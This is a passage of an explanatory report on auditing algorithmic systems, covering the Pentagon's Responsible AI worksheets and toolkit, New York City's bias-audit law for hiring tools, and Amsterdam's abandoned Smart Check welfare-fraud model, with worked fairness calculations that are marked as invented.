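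Each project needed a program manager, a technical expert and help from a dedicated team of ethical and technical specialists. The DIU had such people, but many other offices would not. The department also had no systematic way to decide which projects needed the most scrutiny. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow to share how they ran and updated their models unless the contract required it. Vendors also often put off building tools to monitor or explain a model's behaviour.

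### One statement of concern, from harm to measure

The department later built the worksheets into a larger web application, the Responsible AI Toolkit, along with a database of more than 70 other tools. The toolkit's central record is the statement of concern, a sentence or two about a risk or opportunity that the team tracks throughout the project. The Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* tells teams to give each statement an estimated impact and likelihood, a priority, mitigation options and a way to assess each option. The brevity may help, since Heather Roff, the main author of the research behind the five principles, warned the Brookings panel that people "don't read documentation all that often".

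For the next stage, assessment, the Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* requires "benchmarks of success and failure" for every concern and every mitigation. The team must also set a baseline, decide how to measure errors for different groups of people, check that there is a way to stop the system or roll it back, and ask whether AI suits the task. This is close to an audit item, except that the team chooses its own benchmarks.

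For the knowledge graph, the software has to decide whether the John Smith in one document is the same person as the John Smith in another. The rest of this example, including all the figures, is the author's illustration. The statement of concern might read, "The software may merge two people who share a name, and an analyst may then link an innocent person to a criminal group." The impact is high. To estimate the likelihood, the team collects 1,000 pairs of records that share a name but belong to different people, and counts how many the software merges.

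The software wrongly merges 40 of the 1,000 pairs, or 4%, while analysts working by hand wrongly merge 2%. It does much worse on names transliterated from another alphabet. To mitigate this, the team allows a merge only if a second detail, such as a date of birth, also matches. The team then repeats the test on 1,000 fresh pairs.

| | Before the mitigation | After the mitigation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
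| Wrong merges, transliterated names | 24 of 300 (8%) | 6 of 300 (2%) | At most 2% |
| Wrong merges, other names | 16 of 700 (2.3%) | 4 of 700 (0.6%) | At most 2% |
| Known criminal cases that analysts find | 80 of 100 | 74 of 100 | At least 70 |

The mitigation passes, but analysts miss six more cases because the software no longer joins some records that belong together. The benchmark of 70 documents somebody's decision that this was acceptable.

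The pass is also uncertain. With 300 transliterated names, the standard error of the 2% rate is about 0.8 points, so the true rate could easily be 3%. A careful auditor would ask for a larger test before accepting that the software is as safe for this group as the analysts are.

If wrong merges climb to 5% after deployment, the team should switch off automatic merging until it finds the cause. Restoring the previous version would merge even more people wrongly if that version lacked the new rule.

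In the toolkit's questionnaire on responsibilities, the Department of Defense treats rollback and deactivation as separate decisions. It asks teams who makes each decision and what situations would make them return to an older version. It also asks whether the person who certifies changes during development has the authority to order corrections, has administrator access to the system's inputs, outputs and metrics, and has arranged for a successor.

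These questions are easier to audit than most, because an auditor can ask the named person to stop a copy of the system and watch what happens. For the knowledge graph, the auditor might find that the lead analyst has the authority to stop the system but can't, because only the vendor's engineers have the password.

### What a contract can enforce

A contracting officer, who signs and administers a government contract, can enforce only what the contract contains. For the acquisition stage, the Department of Defense suggests terms on documentation, data access and model audits, and an agreement on who is accountable if a purchased system goes wrong. The officer can check whether a vendor has delivered a document or given an auditor access to its model. The Department also tells teams to budget for monitoring, retraining and routine audits.

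The 2% limit on wrong merges would also be enforceable if the contract made it a success criterion and the department kept its own test records. The vendor would then have a strong reason to meet the limit, because the production contract depends on the prototype's success. If the worksheet said only "monitor for false matches", the officer would have almost nothing to enforce.

Much of the rest depends on the team reporting honestly. An officer who receives a list of eight harms can't tell whether the vendor thought of 12 and left out four. The people who estimate likelihood want the project to continue, as do those who write the monitoring reports when the vendor monitors itself.

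The public evidence that the questions lead to better systems is weak. In a statement for Emerj's *The DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines*, Dunnmon and Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon wrote that the work had sped up projects and helped avoid bad outcomes, but they gave no figures. The 2022 review reports a correlation between vendors' grasp of responsible AI and their overall performance, also without figures. A competent company would probably do well at both with or without worksheets, and the unit recommends treating a good responsible-AI strategy as a sign of general technical competence.

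As with Nokia's guidelines, evidence comparing similar projects with and without the worksheets is missing. In 2024, Johnson and Hanna listed tracking the toolkit's effect on mission success among its priorities. The dashboard for overseeing projects was still in development at the time.

### The rules since January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued a new AI strategy, in which the Department of War (2026) declares that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A section on "clarifying" responsible AI rejects models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. Under such a clause, a vendor could not forbid a lawful use in its own terms, even if it had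 identified that use as dangerous on its worksheet.

The strategy neither mentions nor repeals the worksheets or the toolkit. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy also omits the ethical principles, but does not explicitly withdraw the department's stated preference for meaningful human control over autonomy in war. However, Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office, which runs the toolkit, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. No statute requires the DIU's guidelines, so the board could waive them even where an office had made them compulsory.

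The wider policy was still in place in October 2026, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reviewed it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Responsible AI as the department's current approach to implementing the ethical principles, with the chief digital and AI office in charge of oversight. GAO, which also has its own framework for auditing AI, recommended that the office clarify who does what in the forum where officials discuss responsible-AI problems and address its staff shortage.

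The office that oversees the policy had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, Oliverio reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI that month. Eisner reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that officials acknowledge projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

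Purchasing staff have received new instructions on other subjects. The strategy makes "model objectivity" a primary criterion for buying AI, and *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports an October memo to acquisition leaders on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The DIU's questions about harm and rollback still bind a vendor only if they are in the contract.

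## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in 2021, took effect in July 2023. It forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate such audits for commercial algorithms. The audit reduces unfair hiring to one calculation, which compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races.

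### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. To be covered, a tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that selects applicants for interviews can qualify even if people make the final hiring decision.

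The employer or employment agency, rather than the vendor that built the tool, must obtain the audit, because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, including the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the date the employer began using the tool. Candidates who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice on the website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

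### The impact ratio

The most important result is the impact ratio. To calculate it for a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who move forward) by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose that 300 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 45 of the women. (These figures, and the variations on them below, are invented.)

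men's selection rate = 120 / 300 = 0.40

women's selection rate = 45 / 150 = 0.30

women's impact ratio = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

The men's ratio is 1 because men have the highest selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and again for combinations such as Hispanic women. The department's example of a selection audit contains 23 ratios.

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide who moves forward. For these, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 150 of the 300 men and 75 of the 150 women score above the median. Both scoring rates are 50%, so the ratio between them is 1. But if the employer has only 45 interview slots and gives them to the highest scorers, 39 men and six women, then 13% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.31. The published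 ratio would still be 1. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of the median for this reason, since employers set their own cut-offs.

### A number without a pass mark

The law sets no minimum ratio and requires no mitigation. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.75, or 0.31, may keep using the tool as long as it posts the result.

New York City's bias audits use the same formula as the four-fifths rule, a convention from federal employment guidelines, but the city did not adopt that rule's 80% threshold. Under the federal rule, a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it to. The threshold is a rule of thumb, so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether there was illegal discrimination.

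An employer that posts a low ratio, such as 0.75, gives possible evidence to anyone who wants to sue. If it posts nothing, it risks at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and Wright and colleagues point out that a federal case could cost far more. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to break the city's law by not posting the ratio.

The federal part of that risk may be shrinking. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on unequal effects contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination.

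### How the data can change the ratio

The same tool can produce very different ratios depending on whom the auditor counts. The table starts from the example above and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Women selected | Men selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 of 150 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.75 |
| The tool selects three more women | 48 of 150 (32%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.80 |
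| 50 more applicants did not state their sex; all were women and the tool rejected them | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.56 |
| The same 50 were women and the tool selected them all | 95 of 200 (47.5%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 1.19 |
| The auditor adds a second employer, where the tool selected 400 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men | 445 of 1,150 (38.7%) | 520 of 1,300 (40%) | 0.97 |

This employer would have reached the four-fifths mark if it had selected three more women. With so few applicants, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with a large disparity or almost none. The city's rule does not require audits to report a margin of error.

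Impact ratios are less reliable for smaller groups. In the department's own example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which would include these 17 women, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small to measure. An auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 in an audit of 100,000 people, even though that is plenty for a reliable ratio, but would have to include a group of ten in an audit of 450. In the reports that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted 20% of the ratios under the 2% rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

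Applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the calculation, and the summary only has to include how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues found missing data in 83% of the audits they studied, and in several audits the people with missing data far outnumbered the rest. They calculated the lowest and highest possible ratio for each group, as in the third and fourth rows of the table. The lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the others, 28% of the ratios could still be below 0.8.

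Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) report in *Auditing Work* that when demographic data was missing, auditors often inferred race or sex from names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is male.

An employer may legally rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling can help a small company with too few applicants for a meaningful audit. But it can also hide a bad result, as in the last row of the table, where 0.75 becomes 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained.

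Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In one of these, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores do not systematically favour any applicant, so such an audit cannot show how the tool treats real applicants.

### Why a missing notice proves nothing

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. Each student acted as a job seeker and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

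The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. An employer may not use a hiring tool, may think the law doesn't cover the one it uses, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it prefers to keep private or has posted where nobody can find it. Some missing notices may have gone out by email, which is legal, and the students would not have received them because they did not submit applications. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

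The main cause is that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Two companies could buy the same résumé-scoring software and have different obligations. If one ranks applicants by score alone, it needs an audit. If the other bases 30% of its decision on the score, 40% on the interview and 30% on experience, it does not need one unless it also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. An outsider would have to watch the managers at work to know which company needs an audit, and even then might struggle, because a manager who looks at the score first may give it far more weight than the official 30%.

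The city deliberately kept the "substantially assist" test that creates this exemption. Groves and colleagues read the public comments on the draft rules and found that civil-society groups had repeatedly asked the city to remove the test, while industry asked to keep it. The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that they can properly say they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey by Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

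The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouses or restaurants. A later, wider search by Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work. Some employers had posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool. Outsiders can see when this date is missing, which they can't do with a missing notice, and 86% of the audits lacked it.

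The two studies report different results mostly because they counted different things. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found nine of 386, or 2.3%, below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. If an audit contains 23 ratios and each has a 2.3% chance of being low, about 42% of audits will include a low one.

Both studies covered only what companies chose to post, so neither figure describes the tools that employers use. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In these auditors' experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths mark.

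### What the auditors said

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They found that the calculations were easy but the data was hard to get. Vendors, whom one auditor called the audit's "only adversarial" party, held much of the data, and the law did not require them to share it. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access.

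Auditors also had wide freedom in choosing which records to use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the law allows an audit to exclude particular periods as long as the summary discloses this. One interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewee denied doing so, and the study has no evidence of how often it happens.

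Auditors disagreed about whether their job included advising a client on how to fix a problem. Some thought it did, while others thought that giving such advice meant they were no longer independent. Some employers had another department of the same company do the audit and considered that independent enough.

### How the city enforced the law

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints. In testimony on a city bill, it reported few complaints about the law and described its approach as "education-first". But rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much weight it had.

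In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers were complying.

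The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison does not cover the much larger number that had published none.

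The Comptroller concluded that the department had the power to investigate without a complaint, contrary to what Wright and colleagues believed, but rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so an employer that posts nothing still has little reason to expect an inspection.

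### Changes in 2026

The basic duties were the same in August 2026, when the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described them as an annual audit, a published summary and a notice. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

Enforcement may become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more money and staff. The warning is about the department's work in general, which covers much more than hiring software.

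New York City requires a bias audit but does not prohibit a bad result. Other states have not copied the audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it, but it does not prescribe a test. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit, although courts may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case.

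### Is a narrow test worth having?

The best argument for the impact ratio is that the city requires everyone to use it. A company that can choose its own fairness metric can try several and report the most flattering one. Anyone with the published counts can also check the division. Several of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a standard metric, as long as it suited its purpose. A standard calculation is also easy to repeat. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) built software to run the law's tests, which they describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They also list problems with the law's metrics and with the reliability of the data.

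The law has had some effect inside companies. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such hiring tools for jobs in New York City. An auditor said the audits had led clients to start thinking about responsible AI. Another auditor described the law as a poor first attempt that had to come before better ones.

Critics object that the ratio leaves out most of the ways hiring software can harm people. The audit does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. It also does not test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, so a lottery would score close to 1. The ratio is one of several fairness measures that can conflict, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair welfare-fraud model. It also covers only one step in hiring, so it would not change if a manager rejected most of the women the software recommended. Job seekers who would prefer to have a person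 read their application have no equivalent figure for human reviewers, who may be more biased than the software.

These are good reasons not to call a tool "fair" based on its impact ratios. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. A narrow test can still give good evidence about one harm if every employer that uses such software has to run the test on its own applicants. The city's law meets neither condition, because employers can decide that they are exempt and can dilute their own records with other companies'.

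Two proposed changes could fix both problems without a broader metric. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city to keep every audit in a public archive. Inspectors could then establish a violation by showing that an employer uses the software and has no audit in the archive.

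## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

New York City requires employers to test their software but doesn't require them to act on the results. Amsterdam's welfare department repeatedly tested Smart Check, its software for scoring welfare applications and picking out those that investigators should examine. The department tried to correct the problems it found, and gave up the project when a live trial went badly.

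Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the method and data, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) adds interviews with the people involved. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that comparatively few independent evaluations cover the systems that welfare and employment agencies actually use.

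### The harms the city foresaw

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came to light. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the law behind SyRI, another welfare-fraud system. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

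An investigation can harm an applicant who has done nothing wrong. Investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and the payment may be late. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, told the reporters that more than half of investigations into applications find no wrongdoing. But missing an error can also harm people, because anyone who is overpaid must repay the excess. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city's aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

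The third harm was discrimination. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warns that a model that bases decisions on sensitive information, such as age or gender, can discriminate against minorities.

The city turned these concerns into testable goals. Smart Check was meant to send fewer people to investigators than caseworkers did, find errors in a higher share of the cases it sent, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. In one document, the city projected that the system would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

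### The model and its training data

Smart Check used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates how much each input adds to or subtracts from the score. Staff could see, for example, that an applicant's assets had raised the score. This helps someone question a single decision, but it does not show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another, which requires a comparison across many applicants.

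The model had 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, though they knew the remaining inputs might still correlate with demographic group. Applications that the model scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If investigators had been too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model could wrongly learn that this group makes more errors. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, described this risk of "historic biases". The city conceded that deciding which past cases had been worth investigating was partly subjective.

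The past cases were also unusual because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

### Choosing what to equalise

The city wanted the model to work equally well for different groups, but there are many ways to measure this. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first version of the model, comparing Dutch applicants with applicants of other nationalities.

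| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | The share of flagged people whom the model flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

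The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because flags on them were more often wrong. New York City's impact ratio makes the same comparison as statistical parity.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Officials thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable, but equalising one measure can leave the others unequal. In the following invented example, group A has twice as many applications with serious errors as group B.

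| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with serious errors | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 60 |
| False positive share | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
| False discovery rate | 60 / 180 = 33% | 60 / 120 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 60 / 800 = 7.5% | 60 / 900 = 6.7% |

The model passes Amsterdam's test, yet half of the flags in group B are mistakes, compared with a third in group A. To reduce group B's proportion to a third, the model would have to wrongly flag only 30 of its members. But the false positive shares would then be unequal, at 6% in group A and 3% in group B.

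Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed when the groups have different rates of error. That is slightly too strong, because a developer can equalise both measures by making the model worse at finding serious errors. If it correctly flagged only 60 people in group A, both groups would have a false positive share of 6% and a false discovery rate of 50%. But it would then miss 70% of the serious errors in group A and 40% of those in group B, and more people in group A might later have to repay money.

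Equal error shares also do not determine whether a system is lawful. According to *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### The first test and the reweighting

In May 2022 the city's analysts examined how the model had scored applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

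The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team used reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

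weight = expected share of cases / observed share of cases

The expected share is what the data would contain if group membership had nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 past cases concern Western nationals and 300 concern non-Western nationals, and that investigators labelled half of all cases investigation-worthy. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Past cases | Expected cases | Weight |
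|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 300 | 350 | 1.17 |
| Western, not worthy | 400 | 350 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 200 | 150 | 0.75 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |

Weighting changes the share of investigation-worthy cases from 43% to 50% among Western cases and from 67% to 50% among non-Western ones. The model is therefore less likely to treat signs of a non-Western nationality as signs of an error. Amsterdam raised and lowered the weights in the same pattern.

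Reweighting can do harm if the original labels were right. Ionescu and colleagues simulated data in which a minority had more real positive cases than the majority. After reweighting, the share of the minority's real cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more minority cases rather than fewer majority cases. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the harm. If the labels are biased against the minority, reweighting may correct the bias. Amsterdam's labels were partly subjective, so the city could not be sure whether reweighting was correcting bias or doing harm.

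The reweighting worked on the city's chosen measure, making the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. The team had not tried to correct any other bias, and the model remained biased against men. It also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The city missed this because, as a spokesperson later confirmed, its analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

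### Advice from outside

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates.

City staff presented the plan to the council in late 2021. According to the city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected to the use of age as a risk factor, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other inputs. The council still advised the city to stop in March 2022, two months before the first bias test. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was "disproportionate".

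Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also questioned the reweighting. He pointed out that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The result for parents supports his broader point that correcting one comparison does not correct the others.

The city went ahead with the reweighted model, which was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city's entry in a public list of government algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, describes the model as better than staff at selecting applications and more even-handed on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, now marks the system as out of use but still includes both claims.

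### The live pilot

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications in 2023. It ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, April to August according to the city's project summary, and April to July according to the register. A flag could now lead to a real investigation, but an employee first checked whether the application deserved one. Different employees carried out the investigation and made the final decision.

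The table shows whom the model, or the caseworkers, were more likely to flag wrongly.

| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had changed direction and now resembled the caseworkers' own. Nobody has established why. Reweighting balances the groups in the training data, but it can't guarantee a balance among later applicants.

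The model was also supposed to flag fewer applications than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and it was hardly any better at finding the ones that needed investigation. The 56% threshold was probably too low. If a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance of an error when training cases are split evenly between those with and without errors, the same application has only about a 9% chance of an error in a population where 7% of applications contain one. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold, but finds the change in the direction of bias harder to explain.

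In its own, more favourable summary, the city reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is better supported because it is based on counts that the city supplied and Lighthouse Reports published. Still, the comparison with caseworkers is imperfect because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced their selection during the pilot.

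However, it may be fair to call the bias "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10%. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged 98 of them. The standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 percentage points, so chance could easily produce a gap of about 2 points. If the model had wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, and the rate for women were still 22% higher, the gap would be just outside what chance usually produces.

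The audit is also weaker because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city had not kept what it needed to recreate its original division of the data into training and test cases. The overall findings were the same, though the city's new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain.

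### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Instead, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023. He later said that continuing would have been very hard to justify after the pilot showed "enormous bias". According to the city's project summary, the city stopped the project because it could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty.

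No pilot could meet that condition. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, the city would have needed about 7,000 men and 7,000 women just to measure the gap between them to within one percentage point. That is nearly nine times as many people as the pilot covered. Another year at the pilot's pace would have added between 3,800 and 6,400 people.

Amsterdam's audit office had raised this issue weeks earlier in a report on the city's algorithms in general. It advised the city's executive to make fairness decisions itself and to discuss with the elected council how much certainty to require when ruling out bias. The executive agreed in its *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (City of Amsterdam, 2023) and promised proposals in the first half of 2024. Smart Check had already ended by then, and its team had measured bias carefully without an achievable limit on how much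 was acceptable.

### Whether the safeguards worked

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* credits Amsterdam with following "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook" and concludes that the system still failed. But safeguards can also succeed by stopping a system, and Amsterdam tested its model on real applications, compared its results across groups and ended the pilot within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

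Stopping Smart Check was a form of rollback, but it is hard to call a success because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the decision "a bit like no decision" for this reason. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was unimpressed by the comparison between the model and the caseworkers, since her group had always said that the existing system discriminated.

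The reweighting is harder to defend. It met its target in testing, so an auditor who checked only the test result would have passed the model before the pilot. A useful audit item would also have to cover live applications and groups the team had not tried to help, such as parents. The pilot is good evidence that the earlier test was insufficient, but it was too small to show how biased the model was.

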